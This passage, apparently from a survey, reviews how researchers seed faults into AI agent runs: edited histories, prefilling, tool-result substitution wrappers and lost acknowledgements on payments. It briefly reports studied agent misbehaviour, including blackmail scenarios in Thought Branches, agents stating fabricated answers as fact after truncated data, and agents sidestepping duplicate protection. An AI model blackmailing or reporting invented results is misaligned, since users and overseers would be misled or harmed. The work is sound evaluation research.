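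The researchers gave each model a dictionary that assigned a whole number to each of 100 common words. In every turn, the user named one word and the model had to add that word's value to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that had a chosen error rate, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100.

They scored each update as correct if it followed from the recorded total, even if that total was wrong. If the recorded total is 17 when it should be 14, and the next word is worth −5, 12 counts as correct. Without this rule, a single seeded error could make every later answer wrong by definition.

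Even with a fully correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, a drop that Sinha and colleagues attribute to length. Accuracy fell further as the error rate in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a correct history but still got worse after a faulty one.

Qwen3 models with thinking turned on (they reason at length before answering) stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to those answers, so the stable accuracy doesn't show that the models detected the errors.

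The method lets the experimenter control precisely how many errors the transcript contains, and the running total exists only in the text, so no lookup can contradict it. But when the model also writes out its reasoning, a changed answer no longer follows from the reasoning above it. The researchers tried using reasoning generated by a program instead and still found self-conditioning. When they deleted the earlier reasoning, the models stopped writing any, so the edit changed the way the models worked in addition to the record of their errors.

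### Editing a step of reasoning

The same mismatch can arise from a single sentence. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models in invented scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as an expression of doubt or an ethical concern. An experimenter would insert a wrong step in the same way, although these sentences are not faults.

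Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. For the rest, Macar and colleagues stopped the model at the chosen point, had it generate many continuations, and kept those with the intended meaning, a method they call *resampling*.

Resampled sentences changed the final decision far more than the other inserted sentences did, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. The others had effects close to zero on average. The difference was smaller in the text immediately after the insertion. In the blackmail scenario, 11% of resampled sentences had no visible effect on that text, compared with 25% to 28% of the others, but 67% led to a change of plan, compared with 62% to 65%. A handwritten error that does little damage is weak evidence of robustness, because the model may have ignored a sentence that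 didn't fit.

Resampling can only produce errors that the model sometimes makes at that point. For a rare error, the experimenter may need to draw a very large number of samples or write the sentence by hand.

If a correct step is deleted, models often restate the missing idea later. After a single deletion, the planned fault may therefore never take effect, and the run would count as untriggered. Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out, and used the number of attempts to measure its *resilience*.

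Longer passages can have a reliable effect even when they come from a different prompt. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions that included a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion. They then took the model's reasoning, which never mentioned the hint, and placed increasingly long portions of it after the same question without the hint. Across 40 questions, the model gave the hinted answer more often as the portions got longer. The rise was usually gradual, so changing one sentence at a time could have missed most of it.

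### Whether a model treats the text as its own

With all these methods, a model may recognise inserted text as foreign and handle it differently from its own mistakes. None of these experiments directly tests whether models recognise the insertions. But Macar and colleagues found that sentences from the same model's other runs worked no better than handwritten ones or another model's. This suggests that how well the inserted text fits its surroundings matters more than who wrote it.

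Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own response, which the model then continued. Writing the start of a response in this way is called *prefilling*. In the simplest case, the error is the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. Tsui defined the *self-correction blind spot* as

1 − P(correct answer | error in the model's turn) / P(correct answer | error in the user's message).

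A model that reaches the right answer 20% of the time when the error is in its own turn, and 80% of the time when the error is elsewhere, has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The models usually had the knowledge to correct the error, but when it appeared in their own turn, they continued from it rather than rejecting the text as foreign.

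The result doesn't prove that the models took the error for their own, though. When the error is in the user's message, the model also starts a new turn instead of continuing one, so Tsui limits the conclusion to conversational role. Adding just the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

The location of the faulty history therefore affects the score. ParaRecover presents the previous plan as material to review, which is closer to an error in a user's message, so its scores may overstate how well agents diagnose errors in the middle of their own runs.

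Tsui also used errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When these appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch some of the rest. Injected errors can show that a model fails to use knowledge it has, but they are a poor way to estimate how many of its natural errors it could correct.

Experimenters can control for foreign text by inserting a correct passage from the same source, in the same style and at the same point, into the comparison run. Any effect of the unfamiliar style would then appear in both runs. The takeover just before the first error, which Lim and colleagues used in their phone benchmark, is a similar control for replayed histories.

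### What providers allow

Experimenters who run an open-weight model themselves control the whole prompt, including the reasoning and the start of the response. Companies that offer models over the internet allow less control. In *Prefill Claude's response*, Anthropic used to recommend prefilling (writing the start of the model's response), but only with extended thinking turned off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject any request that ends with a prefilled response. DeepSeek and Mistral accept one, according to *Pre-fix Assistant Messages* in the documentation for LiteLLM, a library that connects to many providers.

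Reasoning is even harder to edit. Anthropic returns Claude's reasoning in *thinking blocks*, which contain an encrypted copy of the full text. The harness must send these blocks back unchanged during a series of tool calls, so an experimenter can't alter the reasoning in them. If the API omits a block's readable text, any text the experimenter writes there has no effect, because the server reconstructs the reasoning from the encrypted copy.

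On newer Claude models, the restriction extends to the text before the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that ties each thinking block to the instructions, tools and messages before it. If an agent has made ten tool calls and the experimenter changes the third result, every later thinking block fails the check. The request then returns an error, unless the experimenter has chosen to have the failing blocks dropped. Anthropic explains in a support article of the same title that people were editing conversations to extract Claude's reasoning and train other models on it. The check applies to all accounts using Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026.

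Similarly, Gemini 3 models return an error if the first tool call in any step of the current turn lacks its signature, according to Google's *Thought signatures*. However, Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* allows for tool calls from elsewhere, such as those in a history transferred from another model.

Experimenters can still add invented events at the end of a history. Anthropic lets developers append a turn from another provider's model as text and tool calls, and Claude's earlier thinking stays valid. Experimenters can add a wrong action this way, but without the reasoning that would normally accompany it. If they edit earlier in the history, they can have the later thinking blocks dropped, but should then drop the same blocks from the clean run so that the comparison doesn't mix the effect of the fault with the effect of losing the reasoning.

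## Replacing or corrupting what a tool returns

Providers' checks on edited histories don't block an experimenter who changes a tool result before the model first receives it. In *result substitution*, the agent's call runs, or appears to run, and the experimenter alters only the result. For example, flight 422 might leave on Monday, but the search result the agent receives lists Sunday. The airline's records and everything earlier in the transcript are still correct.

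Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, write this as a function. A tool *f* with input *x* returns *o* = *f*(*x*), and the experimenter's software passes on

*õ* = *P*(*f*, *x*, *o*; *θ*)

instead, where *θ* sets what to change and by how much. Because the source data stay the same, the correct answer does too, and a wrong final answer can't be a faithful reading of damaged data.

### How the wrapper works

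A *wrapper* is a layer of software between the agent and its tools through which every call passes. Here is how one would put a single false date into a flight search:

1. Intercept the call. The agent requests Sunday flights, and the wrapper receives the tool's name and arguments before the tool does.
2. Check eligibility. The wrapper tests whether this is the right tool, whether the run has reached the planned step and whether the fault is still unused. If any test fails, it passes the call through.
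3. Run the tool. For a false value, the wrapper needs the real result first. For a timeout or an "unavailable" notice, it can skip the tool and return the error itself.
4. Alter the result. The wrapper changes flight 422's date and leaves the format alone.
5. Log both versions, and send the agent only the altered one.
6. Mark the fault as used. Later calls go through untouched, so a second search returns the correct date.

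Skipping the tool in step 3 is harmless for a search. If the call would change a booking, the experimenter also has to decide whether to let the change go through even though the agent receives a timeout message.

Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built such a wrapper for tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It acts as a server towards the agent and as a client towards the real tools, so neither side needs changes. *AgentCheck* (2026) puts its injector in the same place. To check whether the wrapper affected the agents, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues ran every task without it, with it passing everything through unchanged, and with it injecting faults. The first two conditions did not differ significantly on any of 18 tests. Kraishan also tested the injection code before collecting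 data, and confirmed on every task that clean runs stayed free of faults, that each fault fired exactly once, and that a corrupted result left the stored state untouched.

The fault also has to affect a call the agent actually makes. Kraishan chose the target from the calls in each task's reference solution. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) attach the fault to a group of interchangeable tools, so that it affects whichever one the agent calls first. Even a well-chosen target may go uncalled. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) planned 248 corruptions of mathematical tools, but in 27 trials the agent never called the target.

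Such misses can make a fault's effect look smaller than it is. In 55 of Iannillo and colleagues' 450 fault-injection runs, no fault fired, and in 17 of those the agent gave a plausible answer without calling any tool. One agent did a set of unit conversions from memory and scored 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task. Faults lowered the task-completion score by 60% across all 450 runs, and by 67% when the 55 untriggered runs were excluded.

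### Six kinds of replacement

| Fault | What the agent receives | What would get it past the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error and no result | Calling again |
| Missing tool | A notice that the tool is unavailable | Another tool, or telling the user |
| Renamed parameter | An error that rejects one of the arguments | Finding the new name and changing the call |
| Truncated output | Part of the real result, with no warning | Noticing the gap, for example from a separate count |
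| Stale value | A result that used to be correct | Checking its age, or fetching it again |
| Plausible wrong value | A well-formed result with false content | Comparing it with another source |

The last column applies only if the fault behaves as it would in a real service. If the wrapper rejects a parameter name only once, the agent can repeat its call unchanged and succeed. That would not happen if the service had really renamed the parameter.

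The result of a stale-value test depends on whether the agent can see how old the data is. *TRAP* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received an old tool result during a later task. When the researchers removed the fields giving the result's age and version, the agent acted on a very old result in all ten trials. When they left those fields in, it avoided the wrong action in four of ten. Removing a timestamp that the real service provides makes the fault harder to notice than it would be in real use.

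Plausible wrong values vary just as much. Tao and Yin multiply totals, invert ratios, and attach a correct figure to the wrong shop or treatment group. An agent can catch a badly scaled total by checking whether it is reasonable, but that check won't catch a correct figure under the wrong name. Automatic checks also miss some kinds of faults more than others. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), which used faults copied from real incidents, a detector caught 25 of 30 violations in structured values but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside ordinary-looking text.

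It is hard to say how often each kind occurs in practice. Iannillo and colleagues used a language model to classify problem reports from 1,774 public tool projects. Of the 13,824 usable failures, 71.2% were explicit errors, 19.1% were wrong or malformed content and 9.7% were delays or missing responses. They warn that such reports over-represent persistent, reproducible failures. The reports probably also under-represent silent errors, since people can report only the errors they notice.

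### From a broken calculator to multi-step tasks

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broken-calculator test for silent tool errors. The researchers gave five models arithmetic problems such as (2 + 3) × 5, along with a calculator output changed from the correct 25 to 21, 205 or −25. The models often copied the wrong number and made up a justification, and their accuracy fell by up to 47% compared with using no calculator. When asked only whether to accept or reject the output, the models rejected errors more often on problems they could solve themselves. The larger models also caught most of the errors on problems they had failed to solve.

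Unlike those models, which judged a single output already in the prompt, the agents Kraishan tested had to notice the fault in the middle of a longer task. The 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark whose file systems, travel bookings and trading accounts are small programs whose state the experimenter can inspect. The six models formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and a sibling from the same family without extended reasoning. Every model attempted every task twice under each of five conditions, for 1,440 trials. Another 480 trials repeated the design for one pair with an extra instruction, bringing the total to 1,920. Each fault fired once, and a trial ended after at most 15 tool calls.

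A separate language model judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Its input was one tool call, the result and the agent's next words, with no indication of whether there was a fault. Its judgments matched a human coder's on 85.9% of the trials that both had coded. An agent that noticed the fault but wrote nothing about it counted as not noticing.

| Condition | Fault fired (%) | Agent treated the result as a problem (%) | Final state matched a clean run (%) |
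|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 99 | 91.6 | 59.6 |
| Missing tool | 71 | 91.2 | 39.9 |
| Renamed parameter | 74 | 91.2 | 59.2 |
| Silent corruption | 97 | 58.8 | 60.4 |
| No fault | – | 26.8 | 63.3 |

Agents reacted to the three loud faults combined in 91.3% of trials and to silent corruption in 58.8%. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean trials, where the call had succeeded, so some of the reactions to corrupted values would have occurred with the correct values too. The 58.8% on its own therefore overstates how well agents detect silent faults. Compared with the clean trials, silent corruption raised the reaction rate by 32.0 percentage points and the loud faults raised it by 64.5.

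The uneven firing rates have little effect on this comparison. Timeouts and corruptions both fired in nearly every trial and at the same median step, the second, yet still differed by about 33 points. The firing rates matter more for the missing tool, because Kraishan's analysis leaves out the 111 trials in which the agent never called that tool. Those agents had probably taken another route or got stuck. The 63.3% figure for clean runs includes such cases, so 39.9% and 63.3% describe somewhat different groups. Restricting the clean runs to those in which the agent called the same tool would give a fairer baseline.

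It is also unclear how long the tool stayed missing. Kraishan writes that later calls behave normally after every fault, but also that no retry can undo the loss of a tool. If the tool came back, agents gave up on it too early. If it didn't, some tasks may have become impossible, so the 39.9% may partly reflect the choice of tasks.

A trial counted as recovered only if every field of its final state matched that of a separate clean run by the same model. Clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time, so recovery rates should be compared with that figure rather than with 100%. After a timeout, 59.6% of trials matched, a difference small enough to be chance. The differences for renamed parameters and corrupted values are also small enough to be chance. But the study can't show that these faults are harmless, because the 95% confidence interval for clean agreement runs from 53.1% to 73.2%,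 and a real loss of several points could go undetected.

Checking the final state also misses some harm. If an agent reads a wrong account balance and repeats it to the user, every database field can still be correct. In *Outcome Monitors*, corrupted values spread to later steps in about one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace them, and about two thirds of those episodes still passed.

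Kraishan scored noticing, changing course and recovering separately, which showed that they don't always go together. Reasoning models treated results as a problem 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, but recovery did not differ significantly.

### Crossing visibility with persistence

Kraishan's faults each occur only once, so the study can't separate the effects of a fault's visibility and its duration. Zhu and colleagues vary both in ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built from 270 simulated tools. Each task is a chain or network of calls in which the output of one call feeds later ones. A fault is either explicit or implicit, their terms for loud and silent, and it affects either the first call only or every call to the chosen tool. These four combinations, plus a clean version of each task, make 2,000 cases.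 Zhu and colleagues write the false responses in advance, so every model receives the same ones.

An agent recovers from a temporary fault by trying again. If the fault is permanent, it has to find another tool, or stop and report the problem if there isn't one. Among runs in which the agent met the fault, the average recovery rates across models were as follows, when the instructions warned of possible failures:

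| Average recovery rate (%) | First call only | Every call |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 81 | 38 |
| Wrong content | 28 | 18 |

Compared with explicit errors, wrong content lowered recovery by about 54 points when the fault was temporary and by about 21 points when it was permanent. Recovery from permanent explicit errors was already low, which left less room for a further drop.

Part of the gap between the rows comes from the wording of the errors. ToolMaze's temporary errors include "Service Temporarily Unavailable" and "Too Many Requests", and its permanent ones include "Tool Permanently Removed" and "Account Suspended". An agent that reads these messages learns that something is wrong and whether retrying is worthwhile, but it learns neither from wrong content. Giving all explicit faults the same neutral message, such as "Request failed", would remove the information about whether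 to retry.

Many of the implicit faults are well formed but implausible; they include irrelevant responses, missing required fields and violations of physics. Agents still did badly on them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no warning in its instructions, completed 77.0% of the clean tasks but only 5.75% of the tasks in which a single call returned wrong content.

Silent corruption barely changed the final state in Kraishan's tasks, probably because of where the fault was injected. Kraishan's wrapper corrupts the first eligible call, whose result may not matter, while ToolMaze corrupts a call on the task's main path, where later steps depend on the output. Sun and colleagues formalise this with a threshold *ε*. An error is critical only if the distance *d*(*o*, *o*\*) between the returned output *o* and the correct output *o*\* is greater than *ε*, which means it is large enough to worsen the final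 result. A changed price on a flight that nobody will book is below the threshold, so an agent that ignores it has not made a mistake.

### Injecting faults around real operating-system calls

ToolMaze's tools look up their answers in fixed tables, which makes runs easy to repeat but leaves out many of the ways real systems fail. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford) describes RetryRealistic, where agents use real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The wrapper produces most of the nine fault types, including a "database is locked" message and a result with half its rows missing, while the real system produces some others. For example, to create a permission error, the harness removes all access rights from a file before the run, so the operating system blocks attempts to open it.

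Kaynar and colleagues compared each final answer with the true one, which catches false reports that checking the final state would miss. Four agents completed 2,100 faulted runs on 30 tasks. They answered correctly in 45.6% of runs, stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact in 17.3%, and reported a failure or gave no answer in the remaining 37.1%. Truncated data led to false answers most often, in 38.3% of runs. In one such run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

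These rates include runs in which the fault had no effect. In 118 of the 2,100 runs, the agent never made the targeted call. Of the 307 runs in which the truncation fired, 84 had nothing to truncate, for example because the result was a single row. Agents that receive incomplete data therefore probably give false answers more than 38.3% of the time.

The nine faults also differ in which tools they affect and how long they last, so comparing them can't show what the content of the result does on its own. Kaynar and colleagues tested this by holding the injection point, the tool and the persistence fixed, and changing only what came back:

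| What the targeted call returned | Correct (%) | False answer stated as fact (%) | Reported failure or no answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data | 42.0 | 35.2 | 22.8 |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6 | 19.8 | 24.7 |
| A denial | 60.5 | 16.0 | 23.5 |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that the content of a result affects what agents do with it. The last column hardly changes. Replacing a denial with partial data changed the answer from correct to false in about 19 of every 100 runs, because agents often found the data elsewhere after a denial. The effect was much smaller for Llama-3.1-8B, which gave false answers in 37% of runs with partial data and 33% with a denial.

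After a real permission error, by contrast, agents answered correctly in only 6.6% of runs, probably because the operating system blocks the file for every tool, whereas the substituted denial blocks only the calls that the wrapper targets. An agent can also repair the real error, because it is a change to the world state, but a substituted denial leaves nothing to repair. When Kaynar and colleagues allowed agents to restore the access rights, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%.

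### Warning the agent

The wording of the instructions can change the result as much as the fault does. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence saying that the tool can sometimes be wrong, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 reasoning step by step with the broken calculator rose from 46% to 81%. In ToolMaze, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 5.75% to 27.75% when one call returned wrong content. But when Kraishan told agents to briefly check after each call whether the result was what they expected, detection of silent corruption stayed at about 60%.

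Kraishan suggests that a general reminder loses its effect when the agent is also carrying out a plan. ToolMaze's warning is also more specific. It instructs agents to look for missing fields and unreasonable values, which are among the faults the benchmark injects, so the score reflects how well an agent finds faults it has been told to expect. RetryRealistic tested an honesty instruction instead. Telling agents never to invent data lowered false answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not lower them for truncated results, where the agents hadn't noticed that anything was missing.

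### A value with no second source

Replacing a tool's result isolates the agent's trust in what it observes, because the underlying environment is unchanged. This is useful only if the agent can still check the environment's actual state.

When a fault lasts for only one call, the agent can too easily get the true value by repeating the call. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi told agents to reconsider their answer before submitting it, and all 55 of the corrupted trials they graded ended correctly. In 11 of these, the agent repeated the call and received the true value, so it may have recovered without detecting the error. In another five, it made no further call, and the problems were easy enough to solve without a tool. Tao and Yin found that agents answered 89% of corrupted data-analysis tasks correctly in one attempt and 100% when a second, ordinary attempt replaced the first. A second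 attempt with instructions to verify the first answer reached only 90%. Comparing verification only with a single attempt would not have shown that plain repetition worked better.

Retrying does not help when every call returns the false value. In a smaller experiment with 24 tasks, Tao and Yin had agents start over after a corrupted first attempt. The agents were right in all 48 attempts with clean data and in none of the 48 attempts where every version of the relevant value was corrupt.

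Suppose the passenger asks about the luggage allowance on flight 418, and only one tool can look it up. The airline's database has 23 kg, but the wrapper returns 20 kg on every call. Both are ordinary allowances, so even a more careful agent would have no reason to doubt the answer and would tell the passenger 20 kg. Counting this as misplaced trust would penalise the agent for lacking information that the experimenter withheld.

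*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) scores the same behaviour the opposite way. In 750 of its tasks, a simulated tool returns a value that differs from the one a model has probably memorised, and the agent passes only if it uses the tool's value. An agent that always repeats what its tools return would do well on these tasks but fail the luggage test. When a value has no second source, the score depends on which number the experimenter has labelled as true.

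*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one of the agents had access to evidence against the false value, so the final answer alone can't distinguish them. The luggage test becomes informative if the booking confirmation also lists the allowance and the wrapper doesn't alter it. An agent that reads 23 kg there and still tells the passenger 20 kg has ignored counterevidence, while one that never opens the confirmation has chosen not to check.

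## Faults in calls that change the world

When a flight search times out, the agent can run it again at no risk, because a search changes nothing. A call that charges a card is like the ticket update in Xu's example: it may have taken effect before the reply was lost, so a retry could charge the passenger twice, and giving up could leave the fare unpaid. (SSCBench includes the reverse fault, a success message for a write that never happened.)

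### Three boundaries around a change

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) classifies these faults by when the call fails. It can fail before the change begins, during a change that has several parts, or after the change is complete but before the agent receives confirmation. The last case is called a *lost acknowledgement*.

Suppose moving the return flight to Sunday costs £40, and a single tool call charges the card and then moves the booking.

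| Where the call fails | Actual state afterwards | Effect of simply repeating the call | Correct next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | No charge; booking on Friday | Completes the task | Send the call again |
| During the change | £40 charged; booking on Friday | Charges another £40 | Move the booking without a new charge, or refund the £40 if the Sunday flight is full |
| After the change, before the acknowledgement | £40 charged; booking on Sunday | Charges another £40 | Charge nothing more, and confirm the new flight to the passenger |

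The agent can tell from some errors which case it is in. For example, a client that never connects to the server can safely try again, as Leach explains in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*. A timeout or a general server error could mean any of the three. Stripe's *Advanced error handling*, a guide for developers who use its payment service, advises treating the outcome of a general server error as unknown. The agent then needs a next move that is safe in every case, and there are two main ways to get one.

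### Idempotency and read-back

An operation is *idempotent* if performing it several times has the same effect as performing it once. Setting a booking's date to Sunday is idempotent, but adding a £40 charge is not. A service can make the charge safe to repeat by accepting an *idempotency key*, an identifier that the client creates for one operation and sends with every attempt at it. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that Stripe saves the result of the first request with a given key and returns it for later requests with the same key. If the amount or another parameter has changed, Stripe returns an error.

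With a key, the agent can repeat a simple charge without knowing where the first attempt failed. If that attempt never arrived, the service makes the charge. If the charge was complete, the service returns the saved result. If the work stopped midway, the service has to finish it, and Leach notes that the method depends heavily on the implementation.

Idempotency keys also expire. Version 1 of Stripe's API keeps them for at least 24 hours, and Stripe advises developers to stop retrying after that and find out what happened to the original request. Many services don't accept keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin), which proposes a standard header for them, was still a draft in October 2026.

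*Read-back verification* means reading the world state after a write whose outcome is unclear, to check whether the intended change is there. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives the check three possible answers: true, false and unknown. The paper's software repeats the call only if the answer is false, and waits and checks again if it is unknown. The check has to cover every part of the change. In the flight example, finding a £40 charge doesn't show that the booking has moved.

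### UndoBench

Sah and colleagues pair every faulted run with a clean run of the same task from the same random seed. Their main measure counts only the pairs in which the clean run succeeded:

conditional recovery = (pairs in which both runs succeed) / (pairs in which the clean run succeeds).

Counting only pairs in which the clean run succeeded keeps tasks that the agent can't do anyway from counting as failed recoveries. In the main study, two small Llama models ran 12 workflows, each with and without a lost acknowledgement. They completed 83.5% of the clean runs and 39.0% of the faulted runs. Among pairs with a successful clean run, they completed 46.7% of the faulted runs. Much of the difference between 39.0% and 46.7% comes from one storage workflow that failed in all 240 of its clean runs.

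Here too, a single clean run is weak evidence of whether an agent can complete a task. In a later test, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 134 faulted runs when its calls carried idempotency keys, but the paired clean run had failed in six of those cases.

The scoring software checks both the final state and the *effect history*, a log of every change that the services committed. A duplicate may not show in the final state. If an agent charges a passenger £40 twice and refunds one charge, the balance is right, but the effect history shows both charges.

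Sah and colleagues compared the two boundaries, before and after the change, by running Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 with plain retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times. Conditional recovery was 78.4% (593 of 756 pairs) when the call failed before the change and 21.5% (163 of 759) when it failed after. The rates were 79.0% and 21.7% among the 743 matched cases in which the clean runs succeeded at both boundaries, so the gap doesn't come from comparing different tasks. The size of the gap is uncertain because there are only 12 workflows, and its 95% confidence interval is 28 to 85 percentage points.

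The gap is weak evidence of how models choose to respond to a lost acknowledgement, because the retry was a fixed part of the method under test. In the Llama study, plain retry created a duplicate in all 400 trials on five workflows whose services had no protection against repeated calls, while three other workflows recovered every time. The average therefore depends heavily on how many of the chosen services have such protection.

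In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) let models decide what to do after an error. Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated a change in 14% of runs with a lost acknowledgement, a misleading server error or a half-finished batch. When UndoBench automatically retried after a lost acknowledgement, 66% of the same model's runs produced duplicates. The services differ, and Li also told agents to perform every action exactly once, but the comparison suggests that much of the damage in UndoBench comes from the automatic retry.

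Only four of the 12 workflows have changes that can realistically stop halfway. On these, Sah and colleagues compared four methods at all three boundaries:

| Conditional recovery (%) | Before the change | During the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 77.2 | 0.0 | 43.1 |
| Retry with an idempotency key | 77.4 | 0.0 | 46.0 |
| Retry with a local log of the agent's calls | 76.7 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
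| Read back, then retry if needed | 76.9 | 25.9 | 75.0 |

The local log can't show whether a service made a change, so the method that relies on it falls back on retrying and does about as well as plain retry. The 25.9% comes entirely from one workflow, which recovered in all 80 of its pairs. No run in the other three workflows recovered from a half-finished change.

Sah and colleagues' test with the Llama models also makes reading back after a lost acknowledgement look better than it should. The check returned "unknown" in seven of the 12 workflows. The method then did not retry, and it scored 100% because the change had always already happened. A rule of never retrying would do equally well in those workflows, but it would leave the task undone whenever the call had failed before the change.

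### The same timeout with different hidden outcomes

An experimenter can expose such a rule by giving the agent the same error in two cases, one where the change happened and one where it didn't. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) does this with identical histories up to the ambiguous reply. An agent that retries without checking fails when the change happened, one that finishes without checking fails when it didn't, and one that checks first succeeds in both cases. *FinalityBench* (2026) similarly pairs payments whose records look the same when the agent has to decide, though one will later settle and the other will fail.

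Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, record a single decision by the model and replay it in three worlds. In the first, the original request has failed for good. In the second, it is still being processed and will go through later. In the third, it has gone through but a lookup doesn't show it yet. An unprotected retry produces the right result in the first world and a duplicate in the other two. They therefore count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it or the evidence shows that the original request has not gone through and won't later. An agent gets no credit for a safe decision if its unjustified retry happens to succeed.

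Read-back verification fails when the original request is still being processed, because the agent checks, finds nothing and resends it, and then both requests go through. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this without a limit on how long requests can take. Suppose a request without a key times out at time *t*₀, and lookups lag behind the real state by *λ*. If the request never ran, an agent that always completes the task within time *T* of the timeout must resend it by *t*₀ + *T*. Suppose instead that the original will take effect at *t*₀ + *δ*, where *δ* > *T* + *λ*. Every lookup before the resend gives the same answer as in the first case, so the agent resends here too and creates a duplicate.

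In Li's simulated services, six frontier models duplicated a change in 0.5% of runs after a lost acknowledgement, because they usually checked before retrying. When the original request was still being processed, they duplicated the change in 56% of runs. Waiting helps if the maximum delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking made exactly one change in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour did so in 84%.

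### Freezing the model's actions before the fault

Li's agents chose their own response to each error, so the results depend on both the model and the service. To study the software around the model (the harness) separately, Xu collected 96 responses from two models before any fault trial began. These contained 42 distinct proposed actions, such as updating a ticket. Xu then fed the same actions to several versions of the harness, without running a model, and injected ten classes of fault, including crashes, lost responses and duplicate deliveries.

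Freezing the actions gives every version of the harness the same input, which isolates the harness and the target system. After crashes and repeated deliveries, each of the three simpler versions repeated a change in 117 of 200 trials. The full version, which gave each action a stable key that the target system checked, never repeated a change.

Xu then switched off *reconciliation*, the step in which the harness checks the target's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came after the change, the harness could no longer determine whether the change had happened. With reconciliation on, it always could. Preventing a second change is therefore a separate function from determining whether the first one happened, which is the point of Xu's title.

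The repetition rates depend on the kinds of action in the test. In a supplementary experiment with lost and delayed responses, the simpler versions repeated every alert and every ticket update. They never repeated a change to a case's status, because the target accepted that change only from the earlier status and rejected the second attempt. The full version handled about one seventh as many operations per second as the simplest one.

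Freezing the action removes the model's response to the fault. A live model might read the ticket, ask the user, or retry with altered arguments. It might also defeat the protection, as in two of Li's runs, where the agent created a new key for its retry and both runs produced duplicates. Xu's results therefore measure how well the harness handles a given action, but not how often an agent would recover. RetryBench instead fixes the failed call and the service, and lets only the model's decision vary.

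### Whether a duplicate-safe interface is enough

These results could suggest fixing the problem in the service, by making every write accept a key so that agents can simply retry. The evidence for this is strong for single changes. When Li added keys to every write that needed one, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key after a delayed request created a duplicate. Sah and colleagues made all 12 services recognise repeated calls, and recovery after a lost acknowledgement rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates.

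The agent still has to send the right key. Liu and colleagues showed GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key alongside an invalid one. The model used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when they labelled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models always chose the valid key.

Changes with several parts are harder to handle, because an idempotency key on the charge prevents a second charge but doesn't move the booking. If both services accept keys, repeating both steps may still work: the first returns the saved result and the second moves the flight. This fails if the second step is no longer possible, for example because the Sunday flight has filled up, or if the saved result is an error, since Stripe returns the same error each time the key is reused. The agent then has to work out what happened and either finish the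 job another way or undo the first part.

Sah and colleagues conclude from the 0% in the table that keys on individual calls can't repair composite changes. Their experiment doesn't test this properly, because none of the services in those four workflows supports keys, and they tried keys on every service only after lost acknowledgements. Li tested a limited kind of composite change, a batch of database rows that stopped halfway. A key that let the service resume the batch where it had stopped reduced duplicates from 25% of runs to none. This worked because a single service kept track of the whole batch, whereas a card company and an airline have no such shared record.

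The failures in UndoBench's four workflows show that an agent can recover from a half-finished change only if it can inspect each part and has the tools to complete or undo it. In the cloud workflow, the check found that the new version of a service was already running, so the software skipped that step and switched the traffic over. In the storage workflow, the check couldn't detect a partial upload, and the software uploaded the file again. In the version-control workflow, a leftover lock file made the next command fail, and nothing removed it. If the experimenter provides neither a way to inspect the parts nor the tools to repair them, a recovery rate of zero reflects the test's design rather than the agent's ability.

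## Corrupting files, repositories and system state under a working agent

In *state corruption*, an experimenter damages the agent's environment by changing a stored file, repository, process or setting, without altering any of the agent's calls. Every later observation accurately shows the changed state. Unlike a false result for a single call, the damage is still there on a second read. The transcript still shows what the agent saw before the change, which is now outdated.

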